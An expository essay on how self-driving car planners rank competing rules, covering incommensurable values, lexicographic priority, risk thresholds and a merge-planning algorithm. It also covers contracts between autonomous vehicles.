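The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. Two values are *incommensurable* if no unit measures them both. Two options are *incomparable* if no ranking holds between them, not even a tie. (Many other writers use "incommensurable" for options that are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other, which is what "incomparable" means in a rulebook.)

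Two objectives can be ranked even if they share no common unit. The Pythagoreans discovered that the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, meaning that no ratio of whole numbers relates them, yet the diagonal is still longer. People can also rank things by importance without knowing how much more important one is than another. Lexicographic comparison does this when it ranks collisions above lane violations without converting the joules used to measure one into the square metres used to measure the other.

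Some objectives may be only imprecisely comparable, as the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested. A designer might think that crossing the line by a metre is as bad as a delay of somewhere between 5 and 20 seconds. That range is too rough to set a weight, but it is enough to conclude that crossing by a metre is better than a one-minute delay but worse than a one-second delay.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, adds that the problem lies in comparing options, not the objectives behind them. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may still prefer three apples and four oranges to one apple and seven oranges. Likewise, a designer who can't rank lane keeping against clearance in general may be able to rank most pairs of trajectories, and hesitate only over the close ones. But if a rulebook leaves the two rules unranked, any two trajectories that trade one against the other are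 also unranked, unless a higher rule ranks them.

Chang also doubts that values have a fixed order in the abstract. An emergency-room doctor who works 16 hours a day instead of 20, and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals, has not misjudged the value of life or of food, even though human life surely matters more than a good meal. If Chang is right, "safety outranks comfort" is shorthand for many particular judgements, and a designer who writes it into a rulebook should check the results of applying it in particular situations.

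### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. With a higher salary as the improvement, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.
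4. Therefore, the two original careers are not equally good.

The reasoning is the same as in the test of softening the brakes for the fallen rider. If the careers had been equal, the extra salary would have made law the better choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce presented a version of the argument that concerned preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the current debate to the 1986 version by Raz, who treats insensitivity to a small improvement as the mark of incommensurability.

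The logic is hard to fault, but it relies on the judgements that neither career is better and that the extra salary doesn't change this. Someone could sincerely make both because they can't tell which career is better, even though one is.

### Four explanations

In the obstacle example from Censi and colleagues, trajectory b stays in its lane and passes close to the obstacle, while trajectory c crosses the lane line to stay farther away. Suppose a designer has thought hard about the two and can't rank them. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang distinguishes four explanations for cases like this. The last column of the table suggests what each would mean for the designer.

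| Explanation | Is b better, is c better, or are they equal? | What might settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One of these is true, but the designer doesn't know which | Better evidence |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which | A sharper definition of "better" |
| Incomparability | None of these, and no other comparison holds | Nothing about the trajectories themselves |
| Parity | None of these, but a fourth relation holds | A commitment to one of them |

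*Ignorance* probably explains why many pairs of objectives in traffic are unranked. If the designer doesn't know how often close passes and line crossings injure people, crash data might show how to rank them. But some choices seem to stay hard even when the facts are known. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his elderly mother. The student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still not know what to do.

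John Broome explains incomparability as vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does when even counting a man's hairs doesn't settle whether he is bald. Broome's argument relies on a "collapsing principle", which says roughly that if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, replies that this principle produces a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case, and never applies if there are none. Elson still thinks Broome may be right about vagueness, and defends the view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. The small-improvement argument can't settle whether Broome is right because, as *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out, it doesn't distinguish incomparable options from ones whose ranking is vague.

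Raz accepts *incomparability*, while Chang argues that at least some hard cases are cases of *parity*. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, and they don't seem equal either, because a slight improvement to one wouldn't make him the more creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, must be comparable with Mozart. If Michelangelo is neither better, worse nor equal, he must stand in a fourth relation to Mozart, which Chang calls being "on a par".

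Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Chang anticipated the objection and denies that "comparable" is vague.

### The obstacle: a gap or a tie

In the rulebook of Censi and colleagues, b's shorter path doesn't put it ahead of c, because path length ranks below both lane keeping and clearance. Shortening either path by any amount would still leave b and c incomparable.

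This incomparability is harder to resolve than most hard choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang accepts that two careers may be on a par but thinks a large enough raise can make one better. In the rulebook, c would rank ahead of b only if it scored zero on lane keeping, so cutting its excursion over the line from a metre to a centimetre wouldn't be enough. A designer who sees b and c as close rivals could leave the first few centimetres out of the lane-keeping score, or combine the two rules in a weighted sum.

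The evaluator W, which counts the satisfied properties in each rank, gives a different result. Suppose avoiding a blockage is in the top rank, lane keeping and clearance are in the middle, and "path no longer than 60 metres" is at the bottom. Trajectory b is 60 metres long and c is 61 metres. Both avoid the blockage and satisfy one middle property, so they tie in the top two ranks. Trajectory b scores [1,1,1] and c scores [1,1,0], so W ranks b higher because its path is one metre shorter. If the limit were 62 metres, both would meet it and they would tie.

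A designer who uses this evaluator is asserting that passing close to the obstacle and crossing the line are equally acceptable, so an extra metre of driving is reason enough to choose between them. A designer who leaves the rules unranked is asserting that path length has no bearing on that choice. To decide which they believe, designers could ask whether they would cross the line if c were slightly shorter than b. If so, they should treat the rules as equal. If it seems absurd to pass closer to a cyclist to save a metre, they should leave the rules unranked.

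Having no reason to favour one rule over another is not evidence that the two are worth the same, although Phan-Minh and colleagues defend giving them equal values as impartial.

Wang uses a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. The obstacle rulebook fits this model well because one of its two possible completions ranks b above c and the other ranks c above b. When the evaluator ties b and c, its result matches neither of these permissible rankings.

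### Choosing when nothing is best

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a justified choice. An option x is *optimal* if x ≼ y for every available option y, and *maximal* if no available option is strictly better than x. Every optimal option is maximal. In a weak order, every maximal option is also optimal, because if no option is better than x, x must be at least as good as every other option. At the obstacle, b and c are both maximal, but neither is optimal. The options that Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues call "rulebook-optimal" are maximal in Sen's terms.

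Sen illustrated the difference with Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two haystacks. Eating from either haystack makes sense even if neither is optimal, because both are better than starving. Similarly, a planner that acted only on optimal trajectories might find none and stop at the obstacle, even though stopping is worse than both b and c.

Philosophers disagree about whether choosing a maximal option is always justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks that if there are good reasons for each of two incommensurable options, choosing either is justified. Chang thinks a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options, which is why it matters to her that hard cases are on a par rather than incomparable. Others think an option only has to be good enough for choosing it to be justified. Rulebooks already apply this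 standard to some individual rules, since any clearance above the desired distance gets a violation score of zero.

If either option is acceptable, the car could pick one at random. Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often not for choices like the one Sartre's student faced. Random choice is fast, takes little effort and may be fair, but Wang notes that it partly releases whoever chooses from accountability, and a cyclist injured by a close pass would probably not accept a coin toss as an explanation.

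Chance also raises a puzzle, described by Caspar Hare. Suppose comfort ranks below lane keeping and clearance, and two planning programs choose between trajectories b and c using the same coin toss. On heads, program X takes a smoother version of b and program Y takes c. On tails, X takes a smoother version of c and Y takes b. However the coin lands, the rulebook can't rank X's trajectory against Y's. Yet both programs have a 50% chance of taking each kind of trajectory, and X always takes the smoother version. Hare thinks X is the better choice, but philosophers haven't agreed on this. If b and c were equal, there would be no puzzle, because X would do better however the coin landed.

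Chang offers an alternative to picking at random. She distinguishes reasons that come from the facts from reasons that people create through an act of will. When the facts leave two options on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it. Someone who commits to music gains a new reason to turn down law. A developer could similarly commit to putting lane keeping first. That commitment might give the developer a reason to keep the policy, but it is less clear why it would give the cyclist a reason to accept it.

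### The money pump

The main objection to acting on an incomplete ranking is that a series of acceptable choices can leave someone worse off. Suppose a woman has chosen music over law and then receives three offers in turn.

| She gives up | She gets | Why she may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Music | A slightly worse legal career than the one she turned down | Neither is better |
| The worse legal career | A slightly worse musical career than her first | Neither is better |
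| The worse musical career and $100 | Her first musical career | It is better, and worth the fee |

She ends up where she started, but $100 poorer, and the offers can be repeated. This is a *money pump*. It wouldn't work if the original careers were equal, because the slightly worse legal career would then be worse than music and she would refuse the first offer. More generally, if her ranking is a weak order and she only swaps for something at least as good, transitivity ensures that she never ends up with something worse.

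A planner can end up with a worse trajectory in the same way. Suppose the car at the obstacle first chooses c, which is 61 metres long. As it moves towards the line, it replans and finds an in-lane path that now totals 62 metres. The rulebook doesn't rank the two, so the car may switch. It then finds another path across the line, totalling 63 metres, and switches again. Its final trajectory has the same violation scores as c for lane keeping and clearance but is 2 metres longer, so c was strictly better.

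The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that constant switching defeats the purpose of choosing, because a successful career takes commitment. Similarly, a car that keeps switching between objectives may neither stay in its lane nor keep its distance. Chang answers that a commitment to music gives the woman a reason to refuse the first offer.

Broome argues that choosing music over law also means choosing music over any worse legal career. The woman should therefore refuse the first offer unless she disowns her earlier choice. He doesn't think it is irrational to change one's mind and end up worse off, but he finds it puzzling if someone endorses both decisions at once. A change of mind can't explain the switches of a planner with fixed code, because the same program produces all of them. Programmers could make the planner store the options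 it has rejected and reject anything worse, but its choices would then depend on its history, which would make them harder to check.

The money pump is a good argument for consistent choices, but it doesn't show that unranked options are equal, because a total order gives the same protection. If the developer ranks lane keeping above clearance before the car drives, the car won't leave an in-lane path for one that crosses the line unless a higher-ranked rule requires it. The developer could even choose that priority at random, as long as it stays fixed when the car replans.

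### Hard choices for machines

Wang applies this debate to AI systems, including self-driving cars, and argues that they can't recognize a hard choice because they are built to optimize. A weighted score always ranks two options or ties them, while a list of Pareto-optimal options leaves some unranked that people can easily rank. In one of Wang's examples, a car can arrive slightly earlier with a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, or slightly later with every pedestrian safe. The choice is easy, but both options are Pareto-optimal if only speed and safety count.

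Imitating people may not help either, because a recording of a driver crossing the line doesn't show whether she preferred to cross, picked at random, or found the choice hard and then made up her mind.

Wang suggests scoring the options several times, with slightly different but permissible weights, and treating a choice as hard when the scores disagree. Suppose a car can wait 10 seconds behind a parked truck or go 1 metre over the line. One score counts a metre as 8 seconds of delay and favours crossing, while the other counts it as 12 and favours waiting. If the wait falls to 9 seconds, the scores still disagree, as they should for a hard choice. If it falls to 7, both favour waiting. A large enough improvement therefore settles the choice, whereas it wouldn't close a gap in a rulebook. Wang hasn't tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

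Wang's criticism applies less well to rulebooks, which already distinguish rules ranked as equal from rules with no ranking between them. But a planner with a rulebook identifies a hard choice only where its designers have left two rules unranked, perhaps by oversight.

A machine that recognizes a hard choice must still respond to it. Wang reports that Chang wants machines to stop and wait for human input in such cases. Wang objects that driving could involve many hard choices, and that handing them all to a human would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous. The car could instead pick at random, or it could *resolve* the choice, which Wang defines as coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Wang thinks current AI systems can't do this because they can't revise their own objectives as people do. Wang is also unsure whether anyone should build a system that can, since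 its goals might drift from those of its users. Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by deliberating themselves when they complete the rulebook.

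## Acting on strict priorities when outcomes are uncertain

Once a developer has put the rules in a total order, a planner can apply the order by elimination. It keeps the trajectories with the lowest violation score on the most important rule, then keeps whichever of those do best on the second rule, and so on down the list. If T₀ is the set of available trajectories, then

Tᵢ = the members of Tᵢ₋₁ with the lowest score on rule i,

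and the planner can take any trajectory in the last set. For the fallen rider, with lane keeping above comfort, this eliminates first the swerve and then hard braking.

A real planner chooses from a continuous range of steering and braking commands, so it can't check every option. Instead, it solves one optimization problem per rule, and each solution constrains the next problem. For example, it minimizes the lane-keeping score without letting the collision score rise above its minimum.

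Optimizing rules one at a time, in order of priority, can fail if the software searches by making small improvements. Suppose a box lies in the lane, and the car can pass it on the left by crossing the line or on the right without leaving the lane. If the search starts slightly to the left of the box's centre, lowering the collision score moves the path further left until the car clears the box. When the planner then considers lane keeping, it can't move the path to the right side, because every small step that way leads back into the box. The car therefore crosses the line unnecessarily. *Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, calls this weakness myopia, because the planner optimizes each rule without regard to the rules below it.

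### Relaxing the least important rules first

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) first require the car to obey every rule. They group rules of equal priority into classes and put the classes in a total order. If no trajectory satisfies all the rules, the planner allows violations of the lowest class and tries again, relaxing different combinations of classes until it finds a solution. With three classes, numbered from 1 (lowest priority) to 3 (highest), it relaxes class 1, then 2 alone, then 1 and 2, then 3 alone, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, and finally all three. This is the order of counting in binary, so it matches ranking the combinations by total weight when the classes have weights of 1, 2 and 4.

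At each step, the software looks for steering and acceleration commands that respect the car's physical limits and all the rules still in force. It enforces these rules with *control barrier functions*, which are conditions on the commands that keep the car in compliant states. It chooses the qualifying commands that minimize control effort plus a weighted penalty for breaking the rules that the priorities allow it to relax. The weights influence how badly the car breaks each of those rules.

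Xiao and colleagues compare finished trajectories only by the highest class of rules each one violates, and then by the worst score in that class. This isn't a full lexicographic comparison. If two trajectories cross the line equally far and break no higher rule, they tie, even if one also breaks a lower-ranked rule badly.

Simulations by Xiao and colleagues show that strict priorities can produce results the researchers themselves question. In one scenario, a pedestrian has just got out of a parked vehicle ahead. The planner finds a solution as soon as it relaxes the minimum speed, the lowest-ranked of the eight rules, and the car stops behind the parked vehicle. The researchers say this may not be desirable, so they also relax lane keeping and comfort, and the car drives around. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scores 0.058 on lane keeping and 0.359 on minimum speed. Under their ranking, stopping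 is still the better result because it breaks only the lowest rule.

Xiao and colleagues also use the method to grade trajectories, failing any trajectory if they can find a better one. In the same scenario, they drew a path by hand that scored 0.025 on lane keeping and 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles, because it came slightly too close to one. The planner's alternative kept its distance but scored 0.028 on lane keeping and 0.742 on minimum speed. The hand-drawn path failed because clearance from moving vehicles outranks the other two rules. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that failing a trajectory whenever a slightly better one exists could produce too many failures, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

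### When weights can imitate strict priority

A weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority exactly if the violation scores have finitely many levels. Suppose the planner records impact speed in steps of 0.1 m/s, and the car can be at most 3 metres over the line. If each metre over the line adds 1 point, any collision weight above 30 points per m/s is enough, because even the smallest increase in impact speed then adds more than 3 points, while better lane keeping can lower the total by at most 3.

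The weights grow quickly as the list gets longer. If each of 19 rules has a thousand levels, the top weight has to be about 10⁵⁴ times the bottom one. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so when a car breaks the top rule, rounding can erase the differences on every rule below about the fifth.

If the scores vary continuously, there may be no weights large enough to enforce a strict priority. However large the weight on collisions, a slight enough impact adds less to the weighted sum than going a metre over the line, so a vehicle minimising that sum would accept the impact to avoid crossing. Linear problems are an exception because their solutions lie at the corners of the set of options, and there are finitely many corners.

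A more complicated formula doesn't help either. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score can represent the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. The proof is short, and it works even if the second rule is yes-or-no. Suppose the collision score c can be any number from 0 to 1, the car either keeps or breaks the lane rule, and some function f gives better outcomes lower values. Then:

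1. For each c, f(c, kept) is less than f(c, broken), so there is a gap between them.
2. If c′ is greater than c, f(c, broken) is less than f(c′, kept), so the gaps for different collision scores don't overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and gaps that don't overlap contain different fractions.
4. There would therefore be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. But fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the real numbers can't, so f doesn't exist.

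The difficulty arises when a rule with a continuous score ranks above another rule. If collision is yes-or-no and lane keeping is scored as metres over the line, up to 3, a designer can add 4 points for a collision to the lane score, so that any collision scores worse than any lane departure without one.

Penlington and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the weights during the search. Suppose collision has a weight of 1 and lane keeping a weight of 1/k, where k rises over time. A trajectory that touches a rider at 0.1 m/s has a total of 0.1, and one that goes 1 metre over the line has a total of 1/k, so the sum agrees with the strict priority once k exceeds 10. For a touch at 0.001 m/s, k has to exceed 1,000. Every pair of trajectories has some value of k beyond which the sum ranks it correctly, but generally no single value works for all pairs.

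Their method, Lexicographic Descent, starts with a small k and increases it gradually. In the box example, the lane rule would influence the path from the start and could pull it to the right side of the box before the collision rule takes over. Penlington and colleagues prove that the search approaches points where no small change in the controls gives a first-order improvement on the top rule. Solving the rules one at a time offers the same guarantee. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best trajectory, but Lexicographic Descent did better in their driving case study.

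### When any reduction in risk comes first

The main objection to strict priority, which better algorithms don't remove, is that progress and comfort almost never affect the choice. If collision risk comes first and any difference counts, they matter only when two trajectories have exactly the same collision risk, which is rare. A car can almost always make a collision slightly less likely, for instance by driving a little slower. The rule would then prefer 49 km/h to 50 and 48 to 49, and it may end up preferring that the car not drive at all.

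Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) discusses the same problem in ethics, for theories on which some reasons have infinitely more weight than others. If such a reason counts only when it certainly applies, it hardly ever matters, since almost nothing is certain. If it counts at any nonzero probability, the theory becomes absurdly demanding. The reason could instead count only above some probability, but Huemer argues that this leads to paradoxes.

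Wongpiromsarn in effect takes the threshold option in the risk-aware rulebooks of March 2026. Each rule gets a *risk measure*, which reduces its uncertain violation score to one number, and a *risk threshold*. The rule's new score is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0).

The planner compares trajectories' excess risks using the ordinary rulebook definition. All trajectories at or below the threshold have zero excess risk, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. Censi and colleagues' clearance score similarly stops improving once a car is far enough away.

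Different rules can use different risk measures. Four common ones are:

- The *expected value* is the average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability.
- The *worst case* is the highest score that can occur.
- The *value at risk* at level α is the smallest number that the score stays at or below with probability at least α. At the 99% level, it ignores how bad the worst 1% of outcomes are.
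- The *conditional value at risk* at level α is the average score over the worst 1 − α of outcomes. At the 99% level, it averages the worst 1%.

### Four ways past the pedestrians

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. The probability is 0.98 that nobody enters the road, 0.001 that someone steps out whatever the car does, 0.009 that someone crosses if the car slows down at all, and 0.01 that someone crosses only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s².

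The car can hold its speed, brake gently at 1 m/s², or brake hard at 4.5 m/s² and stop just in time. It can also hold its speed and move over by 1 metre, which leaves enough room to miss anyone who steps out. Avoiding a collision ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort both rank below lane keeping, but neither ranks above or equal to the other.

| Trajectory | Chance that someone enters the road | Collision score if they do | Lane keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort |
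|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 0.01 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The collision score is the square of the impact speed. Braking hard invites the most people onto the road but hits none of them. The risk measures disagree about whether holding speed or braking gently is safer:

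| Collision risk | Hold speed | Brake gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |
| Value at risk, 99.5% | 0 | 175 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99% | 22.5 | 175 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99.9% | 225 | 175 |

The 99.5% value at risk for holding speed is zero because the chance of a collision is only 0.1%. The conditional value at risk changes with the level because collisions make up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes but all of the worst 0.1%.

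Suppose the thresholds for traffic flow and comfort are zero. Hard braking and moving over have no collision risk on any measure, so the best trajectory depends on the thresholds for collision and lane keeping.

| Best trajectory | Collision threshold | Lane threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | At least the risk of holding speed | Below 1 m |
| Brake gently | At least the risk of gentle braking, but below the risk of holding speed | Below 1 m |
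| Brake hard | Below both of those risks | Below 1 m |
| Move over | Below the risk of holding speed | At least 1 m |

If both thresholds are high enough, holding speed and moving over tie, because neither has any excess risk.

Expected value never favours gentle braking, because any threshold that accepts its risk of 1.75 also accepts holding speed's risk of 0.225. Gentle braking can be preferred under the worst case, value at risk above the 99.9% level, or conditional value at risk above about the 99.87% level. For conditional value at risk, Wongpiromsarn gives only the level, but the result also depends on the threshold. The threshold must be at least 175, because otherwise hard braking does better on the collision rule, and below the conditional value at risk of holding speed.

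A threshold of 175 is hard to defend because, under the worst-case measure, a trajectory that is certain to hit someone at 13.2 m/s (nearly 48 km/h) counts as no worse on the collision rule than one that hits nobody. The example shows that gentle braking can be optimal under the formalism, but it doesn't show that a sensible designer would choose the settings this requires.

The more plausible settings favour the other three trajectories. With a worst-case measure and a collision threshold of zero, the car brakes to a stop for pedestrians on the sidewalk, or moves over by a metre if the designer accepts that. With value at risk at the 99.9% level and the same threshold, it drives on at full speed. The second setting is equivalent to a *chance constraint*, a common requirement in control engineering, which here limits the probability of a collision to 0.001.

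Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for everyone, but that the formalism can at least be used to explain a choice. If a car takes an optimal trajectory and an alternative would have had less excess risk on some rule, the alternative must have had more on another rule of no lower priority. There must also be a possible outcome in which the alternative would have broken that other rule more severely. For example, gentle braking disturbs traffic more than holding speed, but if someone steps out and is hit, the car hits them more slowly than if it had held its speed.

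### What the thresholds decide

Risk thresholds address the objection that progress never counts, but they bring back a trade-off. Suppose the designer uses expected value and doesn't allow the car to move over. The car then drives past at full speed if the collision threshold is 0.225, but brakes to a stop if it is 0.224. Someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice determines how much collision risk the car accepts for traffic flow and comfort.

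The threshold also creates an odd trade-off. Below it, the planner ignores differences in collision risk, so it will accept a risk of 0.2 instead of 0.01 for a slightly smoother ride. Above it, any difference in risk outweighs every lower-ranked rule. On a crowded street where no trajectory meets the threshold, the car will therefore give up any amount of progress for a tiny reduction in risk, which was the original objection.

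A designer can soften this by listing collision risk more than once. For example, collision risk above 0.2 could come first, then lane keeping, then collision risk above 0.05, then comfort. The ranking remains strict, but it now sometimes favors reducing a collision risk that is already below 0.2. With enough of these thresholds, however, the designer is again deciding how much of one rule to trade for another, much as with weights.

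How much driving each threshold covers also matters. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Killing him is absolutely wrong if he is innocent but permissible if he means to kill them, and nobody can be sure which. Suppose a rule permits shooting when the probability that he is innocent is below some threshold. With two such skiers, each probability can be below the threshold while the probability that at least one is innocent is above it. The rule then permits shooting each skier but forbids shooting both.

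A car faces the same problem when it passes two groups of pedestrians. Suppose the collision probability limit is 0.1%, and passing each group carries an independent risk of 0.08%. If the planner looks only far enough ahead to evaluate one group at a time, it may pass both at full speed. If it looks far enough ahead to evaluate both as one trajectory, the combined risk is about 0.16%, which exceeds the limit.

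Small risks also add up over a fleet's driving. A car that passed a hundred groups a day, with a 0.1% risk of hitting someone each time, would hit someone about every ten days. Wongpiromsarn's probabilities are only illustrative, but a limit that seems strict for one encounter can allow far too many collisions over a year of driving.

Expected values are easier to manage in this respect because, if collision scores add, the expected score for two encounters is the sum of their separate expected scores. A regulator could set a limit per kilometre and a developer could track the total. Value at risk doesn't add this way. In the example with two groups, value at risk at the 99.9% level is zero for each group but positive for both together. Conditional value at risk for the sum is never more than the sum of the separate values, but two acceptable risks can still add up to an unacceptable one.

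### Ignoring small differences instead

If a designer avoids fixed thresholds and instead programs the planner to ignore small differences in collision risk, the planner's comparisons can form a cycle. For example, the planner might ignore differences of up to 0.1 and then compare the delay.

| Trajectory | Collision risk | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 0.08 | 5 |
| Fast | 0.16 | 0 |

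Medium beats slow, because the difference in risk is only 0.08 and medium has less delay. Fast beats medium for the same reason. But slow beats fast, because their risks differ by 0.16. Every trajectory loses to another, so none is best, and a planner that kept switching to a better trajectory would never settle. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of ranking in 1969 and found that some people's choices between gambles followed such cycles.

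A fixed threshold of 0.1 avoids the cycle. The excess risks are 0 for slow, 0 for medium and 0.06 for fast, so the order from best to worst is medium, slow, fast. Each trajectory's excess risk is fixed before the planner compares it with any other, and a lexicographic comparison of fixed numbers can't produce a cycle. More generally, the excess risks are new violation scores, so Wongpiromsarn can rely on the earlier proof that every rulebook produces a preorder.

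Rounding the risks to the nearest 0.1 would also prevent cycles, but it would treat 0.04 and 0.06 as different while treating 0.06 and 0.14 as equal.

The elimination procedure can instead include the tolerance, so that the planner keeps every trajectory whose collision risk is within 0.1 of the lowest. It then keeps the slow and medium trajectories and chooses medium because it has less delay. This always gives an answer, but the answer depends on which other trajectories are available. If the slow trajectory becomes impossible, the lowest risk rises to 0.08, the fast trajectory falls within the tolerance, and the planner chooses it. The car then drives faster and at twice the risk because it lost an option it wouldn't have taken. With a fixed threshold, the planner would still choose medium.

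### Planning a highway merge

The existing planning methods for rulebooks apply directly to risk-aware rulebooks only if the planner uses expected values and the scores add up over time. In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn published an algorithm that also handles other risk measures. It treats each risk as a black box. The planner submits a policy, which is a set of numbers that defines the car's path, and gets back a risk.

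The algorithm uses a search method called *branch and bound*. It assumes that as the policy changes, the risk changes no faster than a known rate. It divides the possible policies into boxes and evaluates the policy at the centre of each one. Suppose the risk at the centre is 5, and the rate limit means it can't vary by more than 1 within the box. Every policy in the box then has a risk between 4 and 6. If the planner has already found a policy with a risk of 3, and the threshold is below 3, it can discard the whole box. Otherwise it may split the box and check the halves.

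Once the planner finds a policy that meets the threshold, it stops trying to reduce that risk and discards only the boxes that certainly exceed the threshold. It then moves on to the next rule. If time runs out, it returns the best policy found so far, with an upper limit on how far that policy may be from the best available on each rule.

Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated merge. The car has 5 seconds to move between two vehicles in the next lane, and all three start at about 15 m/s. The other drivers may respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, avoid making the vehicle behind brake hard, keep a three-second gap, and drive comfortably. The first three use conditional value at risk over 200 simulated scenarios, covering the worst 5% for collisions and the worst 10% for the other two.

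| Rule | Threshold | Excess risk at the start | Excess risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.015 m of overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Braking by the vehicle behind | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Three-second gap | 2 seconds short | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The algorithm started from a smooth path that ignored the other vehicles. It eliminated the excess braking in less than a millisecond and reached its final policy within 22 milliseconds. It used about 50 milliseconds in total, which would allow the car to replan 20 times a second.

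That time excludes the risk calculations. The algorithm needed about 370 risk evaluations, most of which would involve simulating 200 merges. Wongpiromsarn says a neural network would usually replace the simulation in practice, but the guarantees don't yet account for that network's errors or for the limited number of simulated scenarios. The guarantees also depend on the assumed rate limits, which Wongpiromsarn estimated from sampled pairs of policies and then increased as a precaution.

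The collision rule never affected the choice of policy, because the algorithm's bounds placed every policy in the search space below the collision threshold, and the algorithm moved on immediately. The experiment therefore shows that the planner can work through a list of priorities quickly, but it doesn't test a case where avoiding a collision requires sacrificing another goal.

The thresholds are also looser than the rules' names suggest. The gap rule requires three seconds but accepts an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of cases, so the gap in those cases can average about one second. The collision measure averages the overlap between vehicles over the worst 10 of the 200 scenarios. If the car overlapped another vehicle by 15 centimetres in one scenario and hit nothing in the others, the average would be 1.5 centimetres, exactly the threshold. A policy that crashed in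 one of 200 simulated merges would therefore count as fully acceptable under the planner's most important rule.

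## When cars follow different rankings

In Wongpiromsarn's merging test, the other drivers were only a source of risk. If the other vehicle is also autonomous, its response depends on its own ranking and on what its planner predicts the merging car will do. Every violation score depends on the actions of all the vehicles, but each car controls only its own, so two cars can collide even when both follow sensible rankings.

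### What a car may assume and what it guarantees

Phan-Minh and colleagues propose that every car follow an *assume-guarantee contract*. The idea comes from software engineering, where a component's specification lists what the component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return. Phan-Minh (2021), in *Contract-based Design*, traces it back to a logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving facts about programs. For a car, the contract has two parts:

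- The *assumption* is a set of rankings that other road users might follow. Each ranking must include safety and lawfulness, and must put nothing above safety.
- The *guarantee* is a single ranking that the car itself will follow, as long as the others stay within the assumption.

The assumption is broad because human drivers differ and don't always obey the law. It can cover an ambulance that puts speed above traffic law, but not a driver who puts arriving on time above safety.

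A group of cars is *compatible* if each car's guarantee is one of the rankings that every other car allows for. An action is *blameworthy* if it breaks the car's guarantee and so makes another car's assumption false, leading to an unwanted result such as a crash.

The basic ranking that Phan-Minh and colleagues would have a governing body impose comes with three guarantees:

1. A car takes no action that makes a collision inevitable.
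2. It follows traffic laws, unless following them leads to an inevitable collision.
3. It may break the law if that can safely get it out of a deadlock.

The promise to follow traffic laws, taken literally, has no exception for deadlocks. The ranking behind the list resolves this conflict by putting freedom from deadlock above lawfulness.

The guarantee holds only while the others stay within the assumption. Once a reckless driver breaks the assumption, the contract requires nothing of the car, even though this is when the car's behaviour matters most. Phan-Minh calls such void contracts a major drawback of the approach and develops a version that also specifies how a system should react to failures.

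### Two stable outcomes around some debris

Compatible cars can still get in each other's way. In an example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, car Y finds debris on its side of the road. It can stay where it is, or break the law by passing the debris in the oncoming lane. Car X, coming the other way, can keep its speed or accelerate. If X accelerates while Y passes, they crash.

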